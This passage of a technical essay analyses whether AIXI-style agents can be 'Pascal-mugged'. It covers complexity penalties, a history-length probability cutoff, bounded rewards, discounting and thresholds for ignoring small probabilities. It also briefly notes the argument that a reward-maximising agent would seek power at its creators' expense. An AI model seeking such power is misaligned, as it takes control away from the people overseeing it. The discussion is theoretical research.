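If the sum on the right is finite, so is the sum on the left. Bounded utility makes the right-hand sum finite, so after any finite history, the expected utilities of an agent with bounded utility don't depend on the order of addition. But the inequality doesn't guarantee that improbable hypotheses contribute little, because the factor 1/P(Y) can be as large as about 2^100 for a history with K(x) = 100. The agent can pair long programs in any way without changing the total, which still includes every difference in weight or payoff between the two members of a pair.

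## Is the payout hypothesis longer than the history?

Cannell's third claim is that every program in which the mugger does what he says is longer than the agent's history. AIXI's hypotheses can simulate a world and take the agent's observations from the simulation. A commenter on *The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle* therefore expected the complexity penalty for a mugger who keeps his word to be far smaller than the observation history. Cannell replied that the mugger and his threat were irrelevant and that only the tiny probabilities mattered, which didn't answer the objection about length.

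The claim depends on how many bits the payout adds to an ordinary explanation of the history. The mugger's number adds none, even though it is enormous.

### The number is already in the history

Before AIXI has to decide, it hears the mugger name a number, N, and discards every program that doesn't output his words. The remaining programs must all produce the name of N, whether the mugger is lying or telling the truth.

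In 2012 a contributor to LessWrong turned this into a calculation about a mugger who offers N years of fun in return for payment. It uses three pieces of code. W writes N on the machine's internal tape and takes K(N) bits. B reads N from the tape, makes the offer, and grants the N years if the agent pays. C reads N and makes the offer but grants nothing. The ratio of the weights of the two complete programs is

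$$\frac{2^{-(K(N)+L(B))}}{2^{-(K(N)+L(C))}} = 2^{-(L(B)-L(C))}$$

K(N) cancels, and neither B nor C depends on N, so the ratio is the same for every offer. The table shows this with assumed lengths of 5,000 bits for C and 5,100 for B.

| Number the mugger names | Bits to produce it | Offer without payout | Offer with payout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 5,015 | 5,115 | 100 |
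| 3↑↑↑↑3 | 40 | 5,040 | 5,140 | 100 |
| A number of 100 random digits | 350 | 5,350 | 5,450 | 100 |

The random number takes more bits to specify than 3↑↑↑↑3, although it is far smaller. Yudkowsky similarly notes in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that a small Turing machine can compute 3↑↑↑3, so a hypothesis involving that number gets no large complexity penalty.

The calculation compares only two programs, but a construction like Hutter's for broken patterns extends it to all of them. Any program that fits the history can be prefixed with a routine that runs it, finds the number N in the mugger's words, and delivers that amount once the agent has paid. Because the routine reads N from the program's output, its length c is the same for every N. Every program that fits the history has such a modified copy, so programs in which the mugger delivers hold at least about 2^-c of the total weight, however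 large his offer is.

Another forum contributor kept the mugger's statement fixed except for the number, N, and defined an agent as vulnerable if the probability of the payout times its utility exceeds every limit as N grows. Since the probability never falls below about 2^-c, an agent is vulnerable whenever its utility grows without limit in N. Logarithmic utility doesn't help, because taking the logarithm of a tower of threes removes only about one level. A penalty tied to the number of people affected would make the probability fall as N rises (see "Would the length bound work as a rule, and do other cut-offs work better?"), but the universal prior has no such penalty.

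The contributor who wrote out the calculation also pointed out that programs rewarding refusal can use N just as easily. The value of refusing therefore grows with N too, which the opponent in the exchange conceded not having considered. By the copying argument, a larger N needs no extra bits, but which action benefits depends on which kind of program has more total weight.

### Does this contradict Solomonoff's theorem?

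The contributor had written out the calculation to refute it. Solomonoff proved that his method learns an accurate model of its environment, and the contributor thought this was inconsistent with a probability that does not depend on the size of the offer. If so, the length of the programs that deliver N would have to grow faster than K(N), contrary to the calculation's assumption.

The opponent replied that the theorem keeps the environment fixed while the history grows. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states convergence this way, separately for each probability measure in the hypothesis class, and the number of observations needed can differ between measures. The copying argument instead changes the environment with every N and always stops the history at the same point, just after the offer. The theorem doesn't determine what the agent must believe at that point.

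The limit on total surprise is no obstacle either, for the same reason that it allowed program E's late reward. In the example with 3↑↑↑↑3, the program that pays is 5,140 bits long, so the limit is 5,140 bits of surprise. Predicting everything up to and including the offer may use about 5,040 of them. The remaining 100 allow the agent to give the payout a probability of 2^-100 and stay within the limit even if the payout happens. The same holds for every N.

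The opponent also tried the argument on a case where the program lengths are not in doubt, replacing "grant N years of fun" with "print the symbol FUN N times". One program reads N, prints it, waits for an answer, and prints FUN N times if the answer is ACCEPT. Another does the same but prints nothing after the answer. Their lengths differ by a fixed number of bits, whatever N is. If the appeal to Solomonoff's theorem were sound, it would prove that one of these simple programs can't exist.

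### Comparing the lengths

Let d be the number of bits that the payout adds to the shortest explanation of the history. The resulting program has about K(x) + d bits. It is shorter than the history when

$$d < n - K(x)$$

The right-hand side is the redundancy of the history. Nobody knows d for a realistic agent, but the fraction in *Pascal's Mugging* with enough zeros to fill the Bible gives a deliberately extreme figure. If the zeros replace spaces and punctuation as well as letters, the fraction has roughly four million of them, or about 13.3 million bits.

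This fraction is probably much too small for AIXI. A program of 13.3 million bits is 1.7 megabytes, or about 40,000 lines of source code at 40 characters each. A payout program needs much less code than the story suggests. Every AIXI hypothesis already runs on a universal machine with unlimited memory, so the program needn't describe a larger world that contains such a machine. It also needn't simulate any victims, because AIXI responds only to the rewards in its percepts. It does need to recognise the payment, interpret the mugger's number and change the rewards that follow. AIXI's ceiling on rewards limits what the program can deliver but doesn't make it longer.

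Even with the extreme figure, the history soon becomes long enough. The next table shows how long the redundancy takes to exceed 13.3 million bits if a sensor delivers a million bits per second.

| Share of the data that is redundant | Time until the payout hypothesis is shorter than the history |
|---|---|
| Almost all | 13 seconds |
| Half | 27 seconds |
| A tenth | 133 seconds |
| A hundredth | 22 minutes |
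| A thousandth | 3.7 hours |
| None | Never |

Data can be redundant without following a deterministic law. Suppose the sensor records rolls of a die, writing 0 for a one and 1 for any other result. Nothing predicts the next roll, but 1s are five times as common as 0s, so an efficient code needs only about 0.65 bits per roll. The redundancy is about 35 per cent, and 38 million rolls are enough. If the sensor recorded a fair coin instead, redundancy would never accumulate. Under the length bound, the agent's response to a mugger could depend on whether it had been watching a die or a coin.

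Any program that compresses the history gives a lower bound on the history's redundancy, because K(x) can't be much larger than the compressed file plus the program that unpacks it. The true redundancy is uncomputable, like K(x), and may be far greater than any known compressor can detect. If so, the payout hypothesis becomes shorter than the history even sooner.

Cannell's estimate of 10^16 bits for a thirty-year-old gives a more extreme result. If a tenth of this history is redundant, the payout hypothesis can add up to 10^15 bits and still be shorter than the history. The corresponding fraction, 2^(-10^15), would have enough zeros in decimal form to fill about 75 million Bibles. A fraction with enough zeros to fill one Bible corresponds to 13.3 million added bits, which would require a redundancy of only slightly more than one part in a billion.

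Cannell also describes his limit as a probability of 2^-n. If this applies to posterior weights, compressibility no longer matters. The payout hypothesis has about 2^-d times the weight of the shortest explanation. It therefore rises above the limit once n exceeds d by a margin that depends on how much weight the other explanations have. At a million bits per second, this takes about 13 seconds if the shortest explanation holds a substantial share of the posterior.

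### Storing the same history differently

The value of n depends on how the agent's sensors encode what they detect. AIXI's definition requires a finite set of percepts but doesn't prescribe a format for them. If an engineer changes the memory to store every bit twice, 0110 becomes 00111100. The agent has no new information, but its history is now 2n bits long, and Cannell's threshold falls from 2^-n to 2^-2n.

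Writing each bit of an n-bit history twice adds n bits to its length but hardly changes its Kolmogorov complexity, because a short routine can repeat the bits. The redundancy therefore rises by about n bits. The table shows this for a 1,000-bit history with a complexity of 900 bits and a payout hypothesis with 500 extra bits. It ignores the few bits needed to convert between formats.

| Format | Length of the history | Redundancy | Is the payout hypothesis below the length bound? |
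|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed as far as possible | 900 | 0 | No |
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | No |
| Every bit stored twice | 2,000 | 1,100 | Yes |
| Every bit stored ten times | 10,000 | 9,100 | Yes |

In all four formats, the payout hypothesis has about 2^-500 times the weight of the shortest explanation. A second camera pointed at the same scene, or a memory that adds extra bits to detect errors, would have much the same effect as storing every bit twice. If the limit determined the agent's choices, an engineer could make the agent vulnerable to a mugging by adding a backup, or protect it by compressing the video.

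A new format can multiply n by any factor while changing K(x) by only a few bits, so its effect on the bound grows with the history. Switching to another universal machine, by contrast, changes program lengths by at most a constant.

### A new agent and an old one

The redundancy can't exceed n, so an agent that has observed very little excludes every hypothesis with more than a few extra bits. This excludes muggings, but also ordinary possibilities. Suppose the agent has a 1,000-bit history with a redundancy of 100, sees smoke coming from under a door, and considers whether there is a fire in the next room. If describing the fire takes 150 bits more than the shortest explanation of the smoke, the bound excludes it, but doesn't exclude a mugging that takes only 90 extra bits.

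A strict length bound may also exclude the true world. If the world is deterministic and its shortest program has 10,000 bits, the bound gives that program zero weight until the agent has observed more than 10,000 bits. The same happens in a random world if K(μ), the length of its laws, exceeds n. A deterministic program that also specifies the random outcomes is even longer.

AIXI can't identify the true program from so short a history either, but it gives the program a low weight rather than none. A nonzero weight matters because convergence requires the true measure to be in the mixture. Sterkenburg also proves that the agent's total surprise exceeds that of a predictor using the true measure by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is the measure's prior weight. When w is zero, this bound is infinite. The excluded program would return once the history was long enough, and the agent could learn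 normally from then on. But it would have chosen all its earlier actions without considering the true program, and some of those actions might be irreversible.

The limit admits more hypotheses as the history grows. New observations increase n by their full length and increase K(x) by at most about the same amount, because a program can store them literally. The redundancy can therefore fall only by the few bits needed to mark where the stored data end. Once a payout hypothesis is much shorter than the history, further observations can't put it back above the limit, although they can still contradict it.

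The bound is thus strictest when the agent knows least. A payout hypothesis can cross the limit even if no observation has favoured it, as program E does in the toy example.

### Replacing n with K(x)

Replacing n with K(x), as Cannell's critic suggested, would solve the format problem. Storing every bit twice leaves K(x) almost unchanged, so the agent's response to a mugger would no longer depend on how its memory works.

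A length limit of K(x) would need a margin of m bits to keep any alternatives to the shortest explanation. But the history does not determine m, and the rule would then amount to ignoring explanations with less than about 2^-m times the weight of the best one, whatever the agent's age.

The critic's suggestion makes more sense as a probability threshold, with the agent ignoring any hypothesis whose posterior weight is below 2^-K(x). If the shortest explanation has most of the posterior weight, the payout hypothesis has a weight of about 2^-d, so it crosses the threshold when K(x) reaches d. K(x) includes the noise in the history as well as its laws. If a tenth of the sensor's data is redundant, K(x) grows by 900,000 bits per second and reaches 13.3 million in about 15 seconds. If 99 per cent is redundant, it grows by 10,000 bits per second and takes 22 minutes. An agent that watches static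 would admit the payout hypothesis long before one that watches an orderly scene. Under the original length bound, the agent watching the orderly scene admits it first, and an agent that sees only static never does.

An agent with a very regular history would also ignore ordinary risks. After a short run of zeros, K(x) might be only 8 bits, so the threshold would be 1 in 256, and the agent would disregard a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire. After a million zeros, K(x) might be 28 bits, and the threshold would be about 1 in 270 million. The agent would then take the fire into account, although the zeros had not made it more likely.

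## Do AIXI's bounded rewards prevent a mugging?

Bounded rewards give AIXI a safeguard that doesn't depend on the length of its history. Each reward lies between 0 and r_max, and the agent's lifetime ends after m steps, so no program can deliver more than m × r_max in total. Every expected value is therefore finite, and AIXI can always compare paying with refusing. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because it needs unbounded utility. But paying can still have the higher expected value if an improbable program delivers enough reward within the limit.

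A cap on each reward doesn't bound the total reward of an agent that lives forever, because even one unit per step adds up to infinity. Such an agent also needs a discount function, which multiplies the reward at step k by a weight γ_k, where the weights have a finite sum. The size of the cap, r_max, doesn't matter by itself. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged if the probabilities in every environment add up to 1. A mugging depends instead on the size of the largest possible gain relative to the loss from paying the mugger.

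### How far an improbable hypothesis can shift the choice

Let F be a set of consistent programs with a total posterior weight of ε, such as all those in which the mugger keeps his word. Let R be the range of total future reward, the difference between the most and the least that the agent could still receive. Let G be the weighted advantage of refusing across all the other programs. In each program in F, paying can beat refusing by at most R, so

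$$EU(\text{refuse}) - EU(\text{pay}) \;\ge\; G - \varepsilon R$$

If εR is less than G, the programs in F can't reverse the choice, however they distribute their rewards. When ε is small, G is nearly equal to the gap the agent would calculate between the two options if it ignored F.

Suppose that ε is 2^-40, or about one in a trillion, that refusing is better by 5 units if the agent ignores the payout, and that the maximum reward is 1 per step. The range is then the number of steps left. The mugging can succeed only if this number is more than 5 × 2^40, or about 5.5 trillion. At one step per second, the agent would need to have about 174,000 years left.

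The hypothetical agent in Hutter's article lives for 2^32 steps, or 136 years at the same speed. Payout programs with a weight of 2^-40 could shift its comparison by at most 2^-8, or 0.004 units. To offset a gap of 5 units, they would need a weight of more than one in 860 million. If the shortest explanation of the history has most of the posterior weight, the mugging works only if the payout code adds no more than slightly under 30 bits to that explanation. Code that recognises a payment and changes all later rewards probably takes more than that on an ordinary machine, so this agent would probably keep its money.

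The mugger can't improve his chances by naming a larger number, because even a program written to deliver 3↑↑↑↑3 units can give this agent at most 4.3 billion. The effect of a promise also depends on what the agent already expects. If it would otherwise receive 0.9 units per step, a promise can add only 0.1 per step, and the mugger in the first example needs an agent with 55 trillion steps left. A threat to cut all future rewards to zero would take away 0.9 per step, so he would need an agent with only 6.1 trillion steps left.

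The mugger could also threaten to destroy the agent. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that an agent of this kind values the end of its percepts exactly as it would value a permanent state with a reward of 0. No outcome is worse than that when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, death becomes the best possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will seek it. The agent would then treat the mugger's threat as an offer. Adding a constant to the rewards can therefore change AIXI's behavior, because some of its programs stop producing percepts, which makes the percept probabilities add up to less than 1.

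The less reward the agent loses by complying, the less weight the improbable programs need to change its decision. If it loses only a billionth of a unit, a weight of 2^-40 can be enough with 1,100 steps left. Even then the mugging may fail, because the inequality gives only an upper bound on the improbable programs' effect, and those that reward refusal offset some or all of the effect of those that reward compliance.

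Bounded rewards thus protect a given agent against hypotheses whose weight is below some threshold, but no threshold works for every lifetime, because AIXI's definition allows the lifetime m to be any finite number. For example, a payout that adds 100 bits could offset a gap of 5 units once the agent has about 6 × 10^30 steps left.

### Discounting

A discount function limits the range in a similar way. The range, in units of current reward, is the total weight of all future steps divided by the weight of the current step. The next table applies formulas from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* to an agent at step 2^24 (about 17 million) with a maximum reward of 1 per step.

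| Weight of the reward at step k | Range, in current rewards | Largest effect of programs with a weight of 2^-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal until step 2^32, then 0 | 4.3 billion | 0.004 |
| 1/k² | 17 million | 0.000015 |
| e^(−√k)/√k | 8,192 | 7 × 10^-9 |
| 0.95^k | 20 | 2 × 10^-11 |

Geometric discounting, in the last row, gives the strongest protection. With a weight of 2^-40, the mugger could offset a gap of 5 units only if the agent's discount factor were within about 2 × 10^-13 of 1. But discounting protects the agent by giving distant rewards little weight. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) notes that an agent with a factor of 0.95 doesn't plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and rejects this limit for a general measure of intelligence because any fixed horizon is too short for some task.

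With weights of 1/k², the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. At step t, the range is about t current rewards, and half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t. Hutter compares this to people, who seldom plan for more years than they have already lived. The agent's exposure to a mugging also grows with age. After 5.5 trillion steps, programs with a weight of 2^-40 could offset a gap of 5 units.

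The discount Hutter prefers on theoretical grounds, a weight of 2^-K(k), is one of the least protective against a mugging because it makes the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function. With the approximation K(k) ≈ log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k, the range at the millionth step is about 14 million current rewards, compared with one million for 1/k².

### Utility functions other than reward

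AIXI maximises the sum of rewards it receives from outside. Wyeth and Hutter replace that sum with a utility function that assigns a number to each whole history of actions and percepts, including histories that end. They do this partly because an agent that maximises rewards would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, however they chose to reward it.

They require the utility function to be continuous. This means that for any infinite history and any margin, there must be a step after which the rest of the history can change the utility by no more than that margin. A discounted sum of bounded rewards meets this condition. If the reward at step k is between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 2^-k, all the rewards after step 20 together add at most about a millionth to the utility.

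Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent that first takes a certain action at step t receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t. It should take the action eventually, but it always gains by waiting one more step. An agent that waits forever gets nothing, even though its first n steps, for any n, are the same as those of other histories worth almost 1.

Wyeth and Hutter use continuity, together with a finite set of possible actions and percepts, to show that a best policy exists. The same two conditions imply that utility is bounded. If utility had no upper limit, we could group all histories by their first symbol, and utility would be unbounded in at least one group because there are finitely many groups. We could then divide that group by the second symbol, and continue in the same way. The chosen symbols would form an infinite history h, and for every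 n, utility would be unbounded among the histories that share h's first n symbols. But by continuity, all histories that share enough initial symbols with h have a utility within one unit of h's, which is a contradiction. The argument for a lower limit is the same, and histories that end can form an extra group at each step. The argument relies on a property of the set of histories called compactness.

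De Blanc's assumptions leave two ways around this argument. One is that his percepts can be any natural numbers, so the first sorting may produce infinitely many groups, each with its own limit but no single limit that covers them all. For example, an agent whose utility is the number in its next percept has a utility function that is continuous but unbounded.

The other way is to keep a finite set of percepts and give up continuity. De Blanc requires only a computable lower bound on utility that rises without limit. Suppose each percept is 0 or 1, and utility is the number of 0s before the first 1, or zero if no 1 ever comes. A million 0s followed by a 1 guarantee a utility of a million. As long as the agent has seen only 0s, de Blanc's theorem applies. This utility function isn't continuous, because the history of endless 0s is worth nothing but shares its first million symbols with histories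 worth a million or more.

Expected utility is therefore finite in Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI, but the agent may still be easy to mug, because continuity guarantees that utility has an upper limit without determining how high that limit is. A finite set of percepts can include one that displays the number 3↑↑↑↑3, and a continuous utility function can assign that many units to seeing it. The range R is then at least 3↑↑↑↑3, and εR exceeds any ordinary loss unless ε is unimaginably small.

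### Learning from broken promises

Another argument for AIXI's safety is that it can learn to refuse any finite mugging. Each time the agent pays and receives nothing, it discards the programs in which that mugger would have paid out immediately. The probability of a payout should then fall until even the maximum reward wouldn't justify paying.

An agent could meet a series of muggers who each promise it the maximum reward for the rest of its life. If it pays them all and none keeps his word, the first broken promise rules out every program in which all muggers are honest. But for each later mugger there is a program in which he is the first honest one, and stating his position j in the series takes about K(j) bits. Ignoring constants, after a thousand broken promises the hypothesis that the next mugger is the first honest one still has at least about 1/100,000 of the weight of the hypothesis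 that no mugger is ever honest.

Because rewards are bounded, the agent eventually stops paying. With 4.3 billion steps left, paying 5 units is justified only if the probability that the mugger is honest exceeds one in 860 million. The lower bound on that probability falls below this threshold after about two million broken promises, by which time the agent has lost ten million units. Each additional bit in the description of an honest mugger roughly halves the number of payments, and with 30 additional bits the agent would refuse the first mugger. With unbounded rewards, each new mugger could promise more than the last.

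A mugger can avoid this kind of refutation by promising rewards that start later. A program in which the rewards begin at a distant step remains consistent with every observation before that step, as program E does in the toy example. The delay reduces the value of his offer by an amount that depends on the discount. For an agent with a finite lifetime and no discounting, rewards that start halfway through the remaining time can still add up to half of the original total. With weights of 1/k², a promise made at step t of rewards starting at step 2t also keeps about half of its value. With a geometric factor of 0.95, a delay of 1,000 steps multiplies the value by 5 × 10^-23.

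### Threats and untried actions

Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, which the agent can test only by refusing to pay. An agent that always pays never sees what would have happened if it had refused, so the threat stays as credible as before. If the mugger instead promises a reward for paying, an agent that believes the promise and pays finds out whether it is true.

AIXI's convergence guarantees don't prevent a mugging. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. But the agent may underestimate a much better policy, and so never try it or discover the mistake. For example, an agent that always pays the mugger can correctly predict everything it sees and still be wrong about what would happen if it refused.

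Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff. One action is always safe, and the other, jumping, kills the agent. AIXI never jumps, so it never gathers evidence about whether jumping is fatal. Its relative belief in a world where jumping is fatal and an otherwise identical world where jumping is harmless therefore never changes.

Surviving real risks can also mislead the agent. Suppose each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance of death. Every time the agent refuses and survives, its belief in this dangerous world falls by a tenth relative to its belief in a similar world without the danger. After it survives 100 refusals, its relative belief in the dangerous world has fallen by a factor of about 38,000, even if the danger is real. The agent can't learn from the outcome that would prove the mugger right, because it would be dead.

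Some choices happen only once, and Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action determines every later reward. In one world, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and action 1 to a reward of 0, while in the other the results are reversed. Whatever an agent does first, it will get no reward from then on in one of the two worlds. If refusing a mugger had consequences of this kind, AIXI would have to rely on its prior.

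### Dogmatic priors

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much can depend on that prior, even with bounded rewards. Given any universal prior ξ, any computable policy π, and a small threshold δ, they construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 from then on.

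The new prior combines the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\xi$$

It still gives every environment some weight, since ξ does, so it is a legitimate universal prior. Values here run from 0 to 1 and express expected future reward, with discounting, as a share of the maximum. Leike and Hutter prove that after any history h in which the agent has followed π, the action π recommends is the only best one under ξ′ if

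$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > \delta$$

The left-hand side is the value of continuing with π according to the original prior.

The proof takes two steps. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every history the same probability, so observations can't shift weight between them. After any such history, the posterior weight of ν is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)}{\tfrac12\,\xi(h) + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

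The remaining δ/(1 + δ) belongs to ξ. If the agent now departs from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value of departing is at most δ/(1 + δ), which is less than δ. Continuing with π is worth at least V, which is more than δ.

Let π be the policy of paying every mugger, and let δ be 0.01. The agent is then 99 per cent sure that its first refusal will end all its rewards, and it values refusing at no more than 0.0099. It pays every mugger as long as it expects the policy to yield more than one per cent of the maximum possible reward. It would go on paying even if muggers took 98 per cent of everything it would otherwise earn. If π is instead the policy of never paying, the agent refuses with equal conviction.

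More observations do not correct this belief, because 1/(1 + δ) does not change as they accumulate. A single refusal followed by any positive reward would rule out ν, but the agent has no reason to refuse until its prospects fall to the threshold or below. Leike and Hutter prove a stronger result for an agent with a finite lifetime. Every policy, even an uncomputable one, is the only optimal policy under some universal prior.

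In this construction, the new prior makes the threat nearly certain, so the agent isn't responding to a tiny probability, and a test based on small weights no longer protects it. The result shows that AIXI can be mugged on some universal machines despite bounded rewards and a long history, but not that this happens on a natural machine.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but requiring short interpreters to and from an ordinary machine may not exclude them. For δ = 0.01, running the ordinary machine's programs on the new machine takes only 7 extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to specify the ordinary machine, the policy and δ, but a policy like paying on request has a short description.

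The prospect of an eternity without rewards would have little effect on an agent that cares only about its next reward. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with a horizon of one step succeeds at predicting sequences. With a longer horizon and a dogmatic prior, AIXI may keep following a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

The other change is to make the agent explore by sometimes taking actions it considers inferior. A version of AIXI called BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero on any universal machine. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. If it faced a mugger, it would at some point refuse the demand to find out whether the threat was real. If it was, the agent could lose everything the mugger had threatened.

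### Does a limit misstate what the agent values?

A limit on utility guarantees convergence, but the agent or its designer may not actually value outcomes in this way. Suppose that the agent's utility for saving N lives is

$$u(N) = \frac{N}{N + 10^9}$$

Saving a billion lives is worth 0.5, saving a trillion is worth about 0.999, and no number of lives is worth as much as 1. The agent would therefore rather save a trillion lives for certain than accept a 99.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number, even 3↑↑↑↑3. Someone who thinks every life matters equally would say this function misrepresents their values, but someone whose concern does level off could accept it.

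This objection is separate from de Blanc's worry about agents that care only about their percepts. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions can represent many goals besides reward, but they still depend on the agent's history, and they must be bounded because they are continuous.

Raising the limit on rewards makes the agent's preferences more plausible for someone who counts every life equally, but it also weakens the protection. If refusing is otherwise better by G, the agent can ignore hypotheses with a total weight of ε only if its range of rewards is below G/ε. For example, if each life counts as one unit, G is 5 and ε is 2^-40, the agent has to treat all outcomes above about 5.5 trillion lives as equally good. Doubling the limit halves the weight at which a mugger's hypothesis can change the agent's decision, and a limit of 3↑↑↑↑3 leaves the agent almost as exposed as having no limit.

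## Would the length bound work as a rule, and do other cut-offs work better?

AIXI's formula has no cut-off at the length of the history, but a designer could add one. After observing n bits, the agent would ignore every possibility with a probability below 2^-n. This threshold would depend on how the sensors encode their data, because the encoding determines n. The rule also has other problems that remain under any encoding.

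In an eighteenth-century letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very improbable cases as if their probability were zero. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, name the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as recent defenders of this view. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, points out that Smith's proposal can be read in two ways. On the reading Smith prefers, the threshold for a gamble with finitely many outcomes is lower than the probability of its least likely outcome. This reading helps with gambles that have infinitely many outcomes, but it wouldn't stop a mugger whose offer has only two outcomes, payout and no payout. To refuse him, an agent needs a threshold that doesn't adjust to the gamble.

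### What counts as one possibility?

Suppose the agent's sensor records one random bit at every step, and the agent has observed 1,000 bits, so its threshold is 2^-1000. Each exact course of the next 1,001 steps then has a probability of at most 2^-1001, which is below the threshold. The agent therefore ignores every possible course, including the one that will happen.

It can avoid this by grouping futures, but its decision then depends on how it groups them. Suppose the mugger's payout has a total probability of 2^-100, whatever the noise turns out to be.

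| How the agent groups futures | Probability of each ordinary group | Probability of each payout group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whether the mugger pays out | Almost 1 | 2^-100 | The payout counts |
| By every bit of the future | About 2^-1001 | 2^-1101 | Nothing counts |
| Ordinary futures together, payout futures bit by bit | Almost 1 | 2^-1101 | Only the ordinary futures count |

AIXI's beliefs can be represented about equally well as a mixture of deterministic programs or a mixture of probabilistic laws, so they don't determine which of the two a threshold should apply to. But the choice affects the result, since a threshold on deterministic programs would exclude every long noisy future, while a threshold on laws could keep them all.

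Beckstead and Thomas raise this objection against ignoring small probabilities in general. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion and an agent is guaranteed a year of happy life. We can describe that year as a single outcome with probability 1, or as a trillion slightly different years, each with a probability below the threshold. The year is worth the same either way, but an agent that ignores improbable outcomes one by one would value it only under the first description.

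Such an agent can also violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better in every case. In a draw with ten billion equally likely tickets, for example, option A might yield a million units whichever ticket comes up, while option B yields nothing. An agent that treats each ticket as a separate possibility ignores them all, so it has no reason to prefer A.

Small risks can also add up over time. If each of a billion decisions carries a one in two billion risk of disaster, an agent with the same threshold ignores the risk every time, even though the chance of at least one disaster is about 39 per cent.

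### Plans that reverse

As under the original length bound, the agent at first ignores program E, with its large reward at step 1000, and later counts it. E's probability is about 1 in 517 after eight 0s, which is below the threshold of 1 in 256, but after twenty 0s it is about 1 in 513, which is above the threshold of about 1 in a million.

A trader could profit from this. Suppose the agent owns a ticket that pays 10,000 units if E is true. After eight 0s it considers the ticket worthless and sells it for 0.01 units. After twenty 0s it values the same ticket at about 19.5 units and buys it back for 19. It ends up with the same ticket and 18.99 fewer units.

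A fixed threshold prevents this trade, but an agent can still reverse its plans if a gamble has several stages. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) considers several ways of ignoring small probabilities and the trades that could exploit them. One series, the Independence Money Pump, exploits agents that violate the independence principle. According to this principle, if X is better than Y, then any chance of X is better than an equal chance of Y, as long as the alternative is the same in both cases.

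An example with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 shows how the pump can work. Let X be a 1 in 500 chance of 10,000 units, and let Y be 5 units for certain. The agent prefers X, which has an expected value of 20. Now suppose it has only a 1 in 10 chance of receiving X, and otherwise gets nothing. The chance of winning 10,000 units is then 1 in 5,000, which is below the threshold, so the agent considers its position worthless. It pays 0.1 units to replace X with Y, because a 1 in 10 chance of 5 units is worth 0.5. If it then learns that it will receive Y, it pays 1 unit to change back to X.

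The agent ends up either with X and 1.1 units less, or with nothing and 0.1 units less. Either way, it would have done better to make no trades. It could refuse the second trade by keeping to its original plan, but then it would be choosing Y when it prefers X. Kosonen examines policies of this kind and describes the pump as a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities.

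### Ignoring only the extremes

Beckstead and Thomas fix the grouping problem with a rule called tail discounting, which ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best. An outcome belongs to the upper tail if the total probability of getting it or something better is at most some threshold ε. The lower tail is defined in the same way for the worst outcomes. The agent compares gambles by the expected value of the outcomes between the tails, and uses the tails only to break ties. Dividing a happy year into a trillion slightly different years now makes almost no difference, because it doesn't change how much probability lies near the top of the ranking.

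Setting ε to 2^-n makes this cut-off a more coherent form of the length bound, but it protects the agent only briefly. A payout with a total probability of 2^-100 stays in the excluded upper tail until the agent has observed 100 bits. After that, an agent with unbounded utility will pay if the promised amount is large enough. A fixed ε of 2^-40 would keep excluding the payout unless evidence made it more probable.

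The choice of threshold still matters a lot for gambles close to it. Under tail discounting, a chance of improving 10^80 lives that is slightly below the threshold ε is never better than a chance of improving one life that is slightly above it. If ε is 0.00001, a gamble with a probability of 0.000011 counts in full, and a large enough prize can make it better than any certain payoff. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold excludes exactly the objectionable long shots, although they allow that a vague threshold might reduce the problem.

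### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Every way of ranking gambles has some drawback of this kind. Beckstead and Thomas show that a theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff above a guaranteed smaller one, however tiny the chance and however good the guaranteed payoff. In a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight reduction in its probability. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

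In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies shortly afterwards.

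Each exchange looks like a very good deal. If each new ticket is better than the one before and the ranking is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the certain year, and accepting that conclusion is reckless. Someone who wants to keep the certain year must either reject one of the exchanges or give up transitivity. If they would still reject that exchange no matter how many years the devil added, they are timid.

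An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. AIXI is timid because its rewards are bounded, and an agent that uses tail discounting is also timid.

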